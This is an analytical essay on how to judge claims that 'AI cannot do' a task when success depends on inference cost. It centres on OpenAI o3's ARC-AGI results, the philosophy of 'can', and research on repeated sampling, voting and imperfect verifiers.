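# Crediting AI success that requires very large inference compute or cost

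## What does "AI cannot do this" say about cost?

An AI system's performance often depends on how much its operator spends on each answer. The same trained model may fail a puzzle with a few cents' worth of computing and solve it with a thousand dollars' worth. People who predict that AI cannot do some task seldom say how much the operator may spend, which causes problems both for them and for anyone who later has to decide whether they were wrong.

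The best-known case is from December 2024, when ARC Prize, which runs an abstract reasoning test called ARC-AGI, tried the test on OpenAI's new model o3. Earlier language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text) had scored between 0 and 5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) attributed those scores to such models applying memorised patterns and being unable to adapt to anything new. Yet o3 scored 87.5 percent in its most expensive configuration, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, compared with about five dollars for a person. Whether that refutes the people who had thought the test out of reach depends on what they meant by "cannot".

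### Inference compute, tokens and samples

Training a language model and using it are separate expenses. The developer pays once for training, which sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses to answer, and someone pays for it with each question.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe how it generates text. The model takes a list of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the inference procedure, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, usually with some randomness. That token joins the list and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes computation, so a longer answer costs more to produce, and companies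 usually charge by the token.

A user can spend more on the same model by letting it write more before it answers. Reasoning models such as o3 produce long workings, including false starts, and the user pays for all of it. The user can also ask the same question many times. Each independent attempt, called a sample, may differ because the inference procedure picks tokens partly at random, and some rule then has to choose among the samples. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens (an invented price) and one attempt runs to 50,000 tokens. One attempt costs 50 cents and a thousand attempts cost $500, with the same model parameters in both cases.

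For several years this mattered little, because developers got better results mainly by training larger models on more data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the use of extra computation when answering to 2022, when researchers found that models reason better if they write out intermediate steps. It credits o3 and its predecessor o1 with first showing on ARC-AGI what this extra computation could do.

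### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30, in ten colours. The solver has to infer the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rest on simple ideas such as objects and basic geometry, and people need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Some puzzles are public, and ARC Prize keeps others back for scoring in two sets, a fully private one and a semi-private one that a few outside companies may have seen when their models took the test. A solver gets two attempts per puzzle, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous, as ARC Prize (2025) explained when it launched the successor test. A 30-by-30 grid can be coloured in 10^900 ways, so nobody can pass by submitting guesses until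 one is right, and any extra spending has to go into the work done before submitting an answer.

Chollet designed the test to accompany a definition of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. On this view, skill alone is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise it to any level with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

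The 2019 version of this definition does not obviously count an expensive success against a system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* lists prior knowledge and experience as the two resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and includes neither money nor inference compute. A system that infers a rule from three examples after $4,000 of computation has used very little experience of that rule. ARC Prize widened the idea in 2025, when it wrote that how efficiently a system deploys its abilities also matters. It adopted cost as a first measure because cost allows the most direct comparison between machines and people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, treats efficiency in learning and efficiency in cost as the same thing. It finds that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand and takes this as confirmation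 of Chollet's insight, but the price of an answer is different from how much a system had to see before it could learn.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. If so, even a cheap success on ARC-AGI refutes only the claim that AI cannot solve puzzles of that class.

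### Four readings of "cannot"

In its strongest sense, "Language models cannot solve ARC-AGI puzzles" means that no language model could solve these puzzles, however long it ran. One reliable success by a language model, at any cost, would refute this unlimited-cost claim. Failures are much weaker evidence for the claim, because a larger run might have succeeded. Support for it has to come mostly from an argument about how such systems work, such as ARC Prize's account of memorised patterns.

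A fixed-budget claim, such as "No language model can solve this set of puzzles for less than $10,000," is more limited. Only a success within the budget refutes it, so a system that solves the puzzles for $100,000 does not. The speaker can leave the figure out if the setting makes it clear, as in a contest with a spending limit. Fixed-budget claims also need a date, because prices may fall enough for a system to succeed next year within a budget that was too small this year. That later success would not show that the claim was wrong when it was made.

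Sometimes the budget is what a person would be paid to do the same work. "A language model cannot solve these puzzles as cheaply as a person" is a human-cost claim, and refuting it requires both the cost of the machine's work and the pay of a competent person for the same work. Someone deciding whether to replace staff with software probably understands "AI cannot do this" in this sense, even if nobody says "cheaply".

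The remaining reading of "AI cannot do this" is a claim about method, such as "A language model cannot work out the rule; it can only try possibilities until one fits." ARC Prize took this position in 2025, when it granted that brute-force search would eventually solve ARC-AGI, given unlimited resources, but denied that this would be true intelligence. A high score alone does not refute a method claim. That takes evidence about how the system produced the score, and the usual way to get it is to vary the problem. Harding and Sharadin propose a test of this type: if a model is really adding two numbers, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. They cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on standard tests of logical inference largely by using crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough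 words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples built to defeat the shortcuts. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a similar question on ARC-AGI-1, where recent models now score close to the maximum: whether a model that has solved a puzzle has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems.

The cost of an AI success is a poor guide to the method behind it. Exhaustive search is expensive and recalling a memorised answer costs almost nothing, but someone who cares about understanding should accept neither. The ARC Prize Foundation found a hint of memorisation in Google's model Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model used ARC-AGI's correct mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the mapping. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI data. If "AI cannot do this" is a claim about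 method, an expensive success may therefore count against it even when a cheap one does not.

The first three readings differ only in their cost limit. Let *c* be the cost of a reliable success, *B* a stated budget and *H* what a competent person would earn for the same work. The success refutes an unlimited-cost claim whatever *c* is, a fixed-budget claim only if *c* ≤ *B*, and a human-cost claim only if *c* ≤ *H*. The value of *c* can neither confirm nor refute a method claim.

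People switch between these standards without noticing. All four appear in ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result. ARC Prize said that more compute could not have brought GPT-4, an older model, to the same scores. It admitted the cheaper of two o3 runs to a public leaderboard because that run fell under a $10,000 limit. It also said that o3 was not yet economical compared with a human worker, and insisted that the scores did not come from brute force alone. These statements are consistent, but a reader who concluded from the announcement that "o3 can solve ARC-AGI" could have meant any of the four.

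### Why "can" leaves the budget open

The word "can" is generally loose in this way. The classic account is in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976), which proposes that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts those are, though sometimes not very well. For example, an ape cannot speak Finnish, but the philosopher David Lewis could, given only the facts about his larynx and nervous system. Given the further fact that he had never learned Finnish, he could not speak it, and so would have been no use as an interpreter. Replacing "can" with "is able to" or "has the capacity to" does not help, since those phrases are loose in the same way.

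The linguist Angelika Kratzer reached a similar view in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), which argues that both words express a relative notion and defines "can" in terms of compatibility. A phrase with "in view of" can make explicit what the word is relative to. A model can solve a puzzle in view of its training, but cannot in view of the ten dollars left in the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of Jane, who can ride her bike given her own constitution, but cannot given that someone has stolen it. A budget, like the theft, is a fact about the surroundings, and whether it counts depends on why someone is asking.

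One philosophical objection to this account bears directly on budgets. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible and points out that this is too weak. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, yet someone who has never learned it cannot speak it. Similarly, a model that picks its tokens partly at random might produce the right answer on its first attempt, at little cost, so success is logically compatible with almost any budget. A small budget does, however, exclude reliable success. A second objection, which the encyclopedia discusses, is that a system's abilities surely do not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about it. That may well be right, but the account can still describe what speakers mean, which is all that is needed to judge a past claim.

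Harding and Sharadin say a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the inference procedure. In their running example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries, and his test conditions include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase. Looking time is closely analogous to inference compute. Kevin does not lose his skill in a dark room, and by the same reasoning, a model's failure with little inference compute is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

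The definition fits the unlimited-cost reading because it requires only *some* set of conditions and puts no limit on their expense. Harding and Sharadin also recognise narrower, "deployment-specific" abilities, which the evaluator assesses by holding fixed whatever the user could not change in practice. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss budgets here, but a spending limit would fit naturally among those fixed conditions. When the software around a model is elaborate enough, they would treat the combination as a new model, which then gets the credit. A thousand samples plus a procedure for choosing among them might qualify. This may matter if the original claim was that a language model alone could not do the task, but not if the claim was about "AI".

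Still, o3 did the task, so it can do it in at least the thin sense in which a person who rolls a six was able to roll one. Philosophers accept this sense but usually require more for an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime yet lacks the ability to hit it. Harding and Sharadin give a similar example of an imaginary model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of answering any question correctly, but it has hardly any abilities.

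These examples are reasons not to credit lucky successes, but they don't apply to expensive ones. The darts player cannot repeat the shot at any price, whereas an expensive method that works will generally work again for anyone who pays for it. Nobody solves most of a hundred unseen grid puzzles by accident. So the simple thought looks right about claims that set no limit on cost, but it fails for claims that include a budget, because the speaker was denying that AI could do the task at that price. Lewis's advice for such cases was to choose one set of facts and not waver. A sceptic wavers if he announces that no machine could ever do a task and then, after an expensive success, explains that he meant at a sensible price. An enthusiast also wavers if he hears "AI can't do this job" in a conversation about wages and responds by citing a puzzle that cost $4,000 to solve.

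## What did the expensive o3 runs on ARC-AGI show?

Before the o3 test, Chollet was the best-known sceptic about language models' ability to solve ARC-AGI. He set out his view most fully in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Francois Chollet* (2024), released that June on the day he and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than a million dollars for solving the puzzles. Chollet said, without mentioning a price, that "even children can do them but LLMs [large language models] cannot."

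### What Chollet had claimed

Chollet described a language model as a large store of small solution procedures. It answers a question by retrieving and applying one that fits. This works for school mathematics, where the same patterns recur, but each ARC-AGI puzzle requires a new procedure, which the model would have to assemble on the spot. He also complained that an ordinary model learns nothing while it answers, because its parameters stay fixed. The best language-model entry at the time, by Jack Cole, scored about 35 percent by retraining a small model on each test puzzle as it came up. Chollet said the score would be 1 or 2 percent without this retraining.

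If that explanation is right, running an ordinary model for longer should help little, so the most natural reading of "LLMs cannot" is that language models cannot solve the puzzles however much is spent on running them. Chollet never thought the puzzles were beyond computers in general. He told Patel that program search, which tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the examples, already worked well on ARC-AGI, and that its great weakness was how much computation it needed.

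Patel asked what a high score would prove. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year, and added that if one did, people would have to look at how it had done so. He regarded training on millions of similar puzzles as cheating, but had no objection to a model that wrote and ran code. Egg syntax, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused him of "trying to have it both ways". That seems too harsh to me given the interview, since Chollet stated his condition before there was a high score to dismiss. But he set a condition only about training data and none about cost.

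A short LessWrong post from July 2024, *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, argued that Chollet had narrowed his claim in a tweet that seemed to assume open-source AI was about as good at search as the large companies' systems. If it was not, the post argued, the prize might go unclaimed even though some company had a model that could win it. A reply pointed out that the organisers had to keep prize entries offline to protect the secret puzzles, and that a second leaderboard existed for closed models. The post's author later wrote that it had no enduring value. The dispute was over whose AI the prize measured, so it does not support the idea that Chollet had meant "at a reasonable price" all along.

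### Greenblatt's 50 percent

The first serious challenge had come in June 2024, soon after the interview. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024), an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported reaching 50 percent with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model of the kind Chollet had in mind.

He showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text layouts, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and asked it to write a Python program that applied the puzzle's rule. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them on the example pairs, where the right output is known. He then picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and asked for corrections, which gave him about 3,000 more programs. He chose the answer for the new grid by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

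The score comes from 100 public evaluation puzzles chosen at random, with three guesses at each; two guesses gave 48 percent. Doubling the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. The corrections helped more than generating more programs did, and Greenblatt estimated that without them he would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50 percent. He used over a thousand times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work. Commenters disputed the "SoTA" (state of the art) claim in his title, pointing out that an older system had scored about as well on the public puzzles, though only 34 percent on the private ones. Greenblatt replied that he would not have made the claim had he known.

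Knoop had told Patel that a closed model scoring above 50 percent would probably change the organisers' minds about how much computation to allow. Greenblatt's entry was still ineligible for the prize, because GPT-4o is closed and he had used too much compute. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* announced a separate ranking for such entries, with no prize money, and reported verified scores for his method of 42 percent on the public puzzles and 43 percent on the semi-private ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 9 percent on the public puzzles and 5 percent on the semi-private ones. More sampling, prompting and checking had therefore raised the same trained model's semi-private score from 5 to 43 percent.

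In the same announcement, ARC Prize already conceded that unlimited brute-force search would solve ARC-AGI and would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre. The remaining dispute was over whether a language model could solve the puzzles, and whether solving them by search would mean much.

Chollet responded to Greenblatt's method by calling the combination of a language model with a code interpreter "neurosymbolic", meaning that it mixes a neural network with explicit programs. This was close to what he had been recommending. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said that a language model would refute the view that such mixtures are necessary if it scored highly by taking the puzzle as a prompt and returning the answer grid directly.

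Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. It scored only 18 percent on the semi-private puzzles, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) drew a general lesson from it, that testers should compare how much computation systems use as well as their scores.

### The test of December 2024

The o3 test came close to the refutation that Greenblatt's commenter had described. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) notes that the prompt was very simple. As far as outsiders could tell, o3 worked through each puzzle in ordinary language, without running code.

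ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private and 400 public evaluation puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, it used a low-compute setting with 6 samples per puzzle and a high-compute setting with 1,024. As Mitchell understands it, the most common answer among the samples counted as o3's answer. The costs below use the price of the later model o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize now applies to these runs.

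| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Minutes per puzzle | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 | $2,680 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not reported | $8,880 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not reported | $760,000 | $1,900 |

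The table's cost for the low-compute run on the public puzzles differs from the published one. ARC Prize first listed the run at $6,677, has revised its prices more than once, and still gives $66,772. Neither figure matches 111 million tokens at $80 per million, which comes to $8,880.

Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs on the semi-private puzzles, so the extra money in the high-compute run paid for more attempts of the same length. The time per puzzle rose only about tenfold, so many of the attempts must have been made in parallel. The figures for the public puzzles fit this pattern less well. They imply that the high-compute run used about 86 times as many tokens as the low-compute run, although ARC Prize gives the compute ratio as 172.

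OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training set, or 300 of 400 puzzles according to Mitchell. The training puzzles are separate from the evaluation puzzles and generally easier. OpenAI gave ARC Prize no further details, and ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so the scores do not show how much the training contributed.

Even the high-compute run failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles, about 9 percent, and ARC Prize described these as straightforward for people. Solving them may have required something other than more computation of the same kind. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) reports results from a range of other models and methods on puzzles that the high-compute run had failed. Several puzzles remained unsolved, but a solver called BARC got one right in 110 seconds.

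### What the last 12 points cost

Most of o3's success on ARC-AGI cost far less than the thousands of dollars per puzzle that people usually remember. With six samples and $27 per task, o3 scored 75.7 percent on puzzles where GPT-4o alone had scored 5 percent and o1-preview had scored 18 percent. The high-compute run used 172 times as much computation and scored 11.8 points higher.

Since 172 is a little more than two factors of ten (10^2.24), the gain comes to 11.8 / 2.24, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. That is about 1.6 points per doubling, roughly half of what Greenblatt got from GPT-4o, although he started from a much lower score and had more unsolved puzzles left to gain. In money, the high-compute run cost $453,320 more and solved about 12 more puzzles:

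($456,000 − $2,680) / 11.8 ≈ $38,000 per extra puzzle solved.

The low-compute run cost an average of about $35 per puzzle solved, and the high-compute run about $5,200. The high-compute average understates the cost of each additional puzzle solved, because it includes all the puzzles that six samples would have solved anyway.

Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and with only 100 puzzles, each has a standard error of roughly 3 or 4 points. If the trend did continue, solving the remaining 12.5 percent would take more than 200 times the computation of the high-compute run, at a cost of around $100 million. I doubt anyone would learn much from trying. The high-compute run did show that using more than six samples still improved the score, and ARC Prize drew the modest conclusion that performance on novel tasks improves with more compute "at least up to this level".

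### How Chollet and Marcus responded

Chollet revised his earlier position instead of using the cost to defend it. In ARC Prize's announcement, he called the result a genuine breakthrough, said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He now argued that the old models could only fetch stored procedures, while o3 could combine them into new ones by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising. He admitted that this was speculation, as OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

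Chollet did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30 percent on the next version of the test even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. In a January 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but gives little indication of how much. He had suggested a pass would mean more in his interview with Patel, where he said that a score of 80 percent, from a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test, would "quite possibly" put language models on track for AGI.

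The day after the demonstration, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*, called the ARC-AGI results "truly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show and had not let outsiders try the model on other kinds of problem. He also called it "insanely expensive", citing an estimate that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying online workers. At the current listed price, the ratio is about 900 for the high-compute run and about 5 for the low-compute run, which he did not mention.

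Marcus made a stronger objection in his next post, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*. He argued that viewers would have thought o3 took the test without practice, as a person would, when OpenAI had trained it on what he believed were hundreds of public examples. Without a test of the untrained version, he wrote, nobody could compare o3 with people directly. He added that the published graphs made the jump from o1 to o3 look bigger by leaving out a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had scored about halfway between them. Both complaints seem fair. They weaken the comparison with a child who has never seen such a puzzle, and they apply to the cheap run as much as the expensive one. But o3's result still counts against the claim that language models cannot solve the puzzles, because that claim allowed for training on a moderate number of examples. Chollet had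 accepted in the interview that an entrant might need to teach a model the basics, and had objected to training on millions of puzzles.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the version tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 percent on the semi-private puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. These settings control how long the model reasons and do not correspond to December's low-compute and high-compute runs. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before timing out or failing. It got 82 percent of those right, but ARC Prize did not count this as a score because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. On ARC-AGI-2, the new version of the test, the released model scored below 3 percent.

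Marcus took this as a failure to replicate. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* (2025), he quoted Knoop's statement that the attempt at the high setting had used up a budget of more than $50,000, and compared the affair to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. That comparison goes too far. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adjusted for chat and other products and not trained directly on ARC-AGI. It also said that the released version had less computation available than the December one. A lower score from a different model with less computation does not show that the December scores were wrong, and ARC Prize had verified those scores itself.

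Marcus was still right that people who bought o3 could not get what they had seen in the demonstration. Critics had asked for results from a cheaper version that had not been trained on ARC-AGI tasks, which would have been informative. The released o3 is a poor substitute because OpenAI changed both the training and the amount of computation, so nobody outside the company can say which change lowered the score more.

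### Which claims the runs refuted

o3's low-compute run in December 2024 was enough to refute the unlimited-cost claim about language models. The claim can be defended only by saying that o3 is not really a language model. Chollet's account of a search with a separate judge would give this defense some support, but Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that o3 might simply be one language model producing text, in which case the defense fails.

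ARC Prize's narrower claim that more compute could not have brought GPT-4 to these scores had still not been refuted. The o3 runs could not test it, and Greenblatt's work makes me less sure of it than ARC Prize was. He estimated that GPT-4o would reach 70 percent with about 2 million programs per puzzle if his trends held, though he called that assumption dubious.

Whether the o3 runs refuted a claim about a fixed budget depends on the score as well as the budget. They refuted the claim that no language model could reach 75 percent on the semi-private puzzles for under $10,000, the limit on the public leaderboard. They did not refute the same claim about 85 percent, the threshold for the main prize, because only the $456,000 run passed it. Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. Only the expensive run reached that score on the semi-private puzzles,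 but the cheaper run also reached it on the public ones. I would count this as a miss for Chollet, since he had attached a condition about training and none about money.

The runs did not affect the claim about human cost. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, and o3 cost more than that in both runs. In the cheaper run, it was also less accurate than a smart person.

The runs did not settle the method claim either. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue that o3's 87.5 percent came from knowledge and computing resources, which together allow an effective search, and that none of this is intelligence. They say ARC-AGI lets a system try huge numbers of poor solutions. That describes the high-compute run better than the low-compute one, though a single sample of 56,000 tokens also has room for many false starts. The scores alone cannot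 show how o3 used those tokens.

Mitchell's group later examined the rules themselves, using the released o3 and ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles each built around one idea such as "top versus bottom". For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the researchers gave the puzzles to o3 and models from two other companies, and judged by hand the rules stated by the models and by a group of people. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows a case in which o3 produced the correct grid, so a test that scores only the final grid would have marked it correct. But the rule o3 used did not mention top or bottom and failed on two of the puzzle's own examples.

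## Does success count if it took a thousand attempts?

In the high-compute run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, but the test accepts only two answers, so some procedure had to choose what to submit without knowing the solution. Whether a system deserves credit depends more on how well such a procedure works than on how many attempts the system made.

### Longer reasoning, voting and verifiers

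A single attempt produces one answer, however long the model reasons. When a model is sampled many times, the simplest way to choose among its answers is a majority vote, in which software returns the most common final answer. The software only has to check whether two answers are the same, not whether they are right, so voting suits numbers and coloured grids better than essays.

Some tasks have a verifier, a procedure that checks candidate answers, so the operator can keep sampling until one passes. A test suite can check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. Greenblatt's method used both a verifier (each puzzle's example pairs) and a vote, while o3 seems to have combined long reasoning with a vote.

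The benefit of drawing more samples is easy to calculate for a single problem. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* samples fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt (*p*) and makes 300 independent attempts (*k*), its chance of producing at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

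The operator then has about 3 right answers among 297 wrong ones. If someone uses the answer key to pick a right one, the system hasn't solved the problem. Voting doesn't help if a fifth of the samples give the same wrong answer, because that answer gets about 60 votes and the right one gets about 3. Drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

"At least one success in *k* samples" is therefore too weak a standard for an ability. Even the imaginary model that picks every token at random would meet it with enough samples. A system deserves credit if it can also pick out the right answer without the answer key. The same 1 percent model, attached to a proof checker and allowed 300 samples, will deliver a correct proof about 95 times in 100. This reliable success refutes the claim that AI could not prove the theorem even at unlimited cost.

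### How far repeated sampling goes

Two papers from 2024 measured what repeated sampling could do. The models they tested are long out of date, but the problem of choosing among samples remains. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. The problems came from two sets of mathematical word problems, a set of formal proofs, CodeContests (programming-contest problems), and SWE-bench Lite (real bug reports and feature requests from software projects).

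Coverage rose on all five. The last column below shows what the formula would predict if every problem in a set were equally hard for the model.

| Model and task | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples | Prediction if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, word problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) | nearly 100% |
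| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) | nearly 100% |

Real coverage falls far short of the prediction because a model has a fair chance on some problems and almost none on others. Extra samples solve the easier problems early, and each further gain then requires multiplying the number of samples. Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* often follows *c* ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*), where *k* is the number of samples and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Over a wide range, coverage grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*. Greenblatt's gain of about 3 points for each doubling on ARC-AGI follows the same pattern.

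All eight models in the Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Failing 10,000 times on one problem suggests that a model's chance of solving it is below about 0.03 percent per sample, but doesn't show that the model could never solve it.

Several attempts with one model can cost less than a single attempt with another. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. Discounting a success because it took several attempts would, in this case, penalize the approach that solved the most issues at the lowest cost.

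These software tasks came with test suites that could serve as verifiers. The word problems did not, and most of the gains there could not be realized. For the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answers by voting and with a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. For more than half the problems, the samples included a right answer that none of the methods picked.

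These right answers were probably not mostly flukes, so a better verifier would have had valid solutions to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's solutions that reached correct answers on GSM8K, the easier set of word problems, and found the reasoning valid in over 90 percent of them.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

On the software tasks, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a program and to score it, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. Stroebl and colleagues accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then ran the thorough ones to check whether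 it was correct.

Many accepted programs were wrong, and weaker models produced more of these false positives. A simple calculation shows why extra samples can't fix this. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This expression does not depend on the number of samples. If *p* and *f* are both 1 percent, an accepted answer is right only about half the time, whether the operator draws a hundred samples or a billion. A stronger model that is right 60 percent of the time does better on its first attempt, without a verifier.

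Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On these tasks, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. They also asked how many attempts an operator should allow if a correct program earns one point and a wrong one carries a penalty. Even when computation was free, the best number was often five or fewer, because a problem that needs many attempts tends to be hard, and the first program to pass is then more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

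A verifier that rejects correct answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong ones. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 contest problems through the official tests, which rejected solutions to 35 of them. Such rejections make the operator pay for more samples, but they don't usually limit accuracy the way accepting wrong answers does. A proof checker avoids that limit because it never accepts an invalid proof. Taking ten thousand attempts therefore doesn't make a proof less valuable, but it does make a program suspect if the program only had to pass a thin test suite.

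*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, offers evidence on whether reasoning models are just a more efficient way of sampling. It compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts at equal token budgets, which the ordinary models could spend on more samples. Coverage was about the same on a subset of MATH, but the reasoning models had higher coverage on two harder and more recent mathematics contests. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the problems were harder or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. Measuring coverage also favors the ordinary models, which in practice would still have to choose among their samples.

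### Was o3 using brute force?

Brute force, strictly, means working through the possibilities without any idea of which are likely. It did well on ARC-AGI long before language models did. The winner of a 2020 contest wrote a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, and it solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize later said that brute force with "zero AI" could solve at least half of ARC-AGI. Its objection was to the budget required, since beating the test by generating and checking programs would take more than 100 million of them.

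Melanie Mitchell's first reaction to the o3 result was that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose." In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she explained that she had found the test attractive partly because a solver was supposed to need few examples, little training and little computation. The 2024 contest winners had already disappointed her on all three counts. She withdrew the term "brute force" but not her complaint about the amount of computation. Because a trained model writes each chain of reasoning, she now thought the process was closer to heuristic search, in which rough judgement guides the choice of what to explore. She compared it with the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions using an evaluation rule that people had written, and the Go program AlphaGo, whose trained networks picked out promising moves.

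Chollet answered this kind of complaint by claiming that more compute would not have brought GPT-4 to o3's scores. As evidence, ARC Prize pointed out that ever larger language models had stayed far below what basic enumeration achieved years earlier. But that concerns larger models, not more samples from the same model, and Greenblatt's results with GPT-4o show that the difference matters. A weaker version of Chollet's claim still holds, because even with thousands of programs per puzzle and a verifier, Greenblatt scored far lower than o3 did with six samples, which are too few for an exhaustive search.

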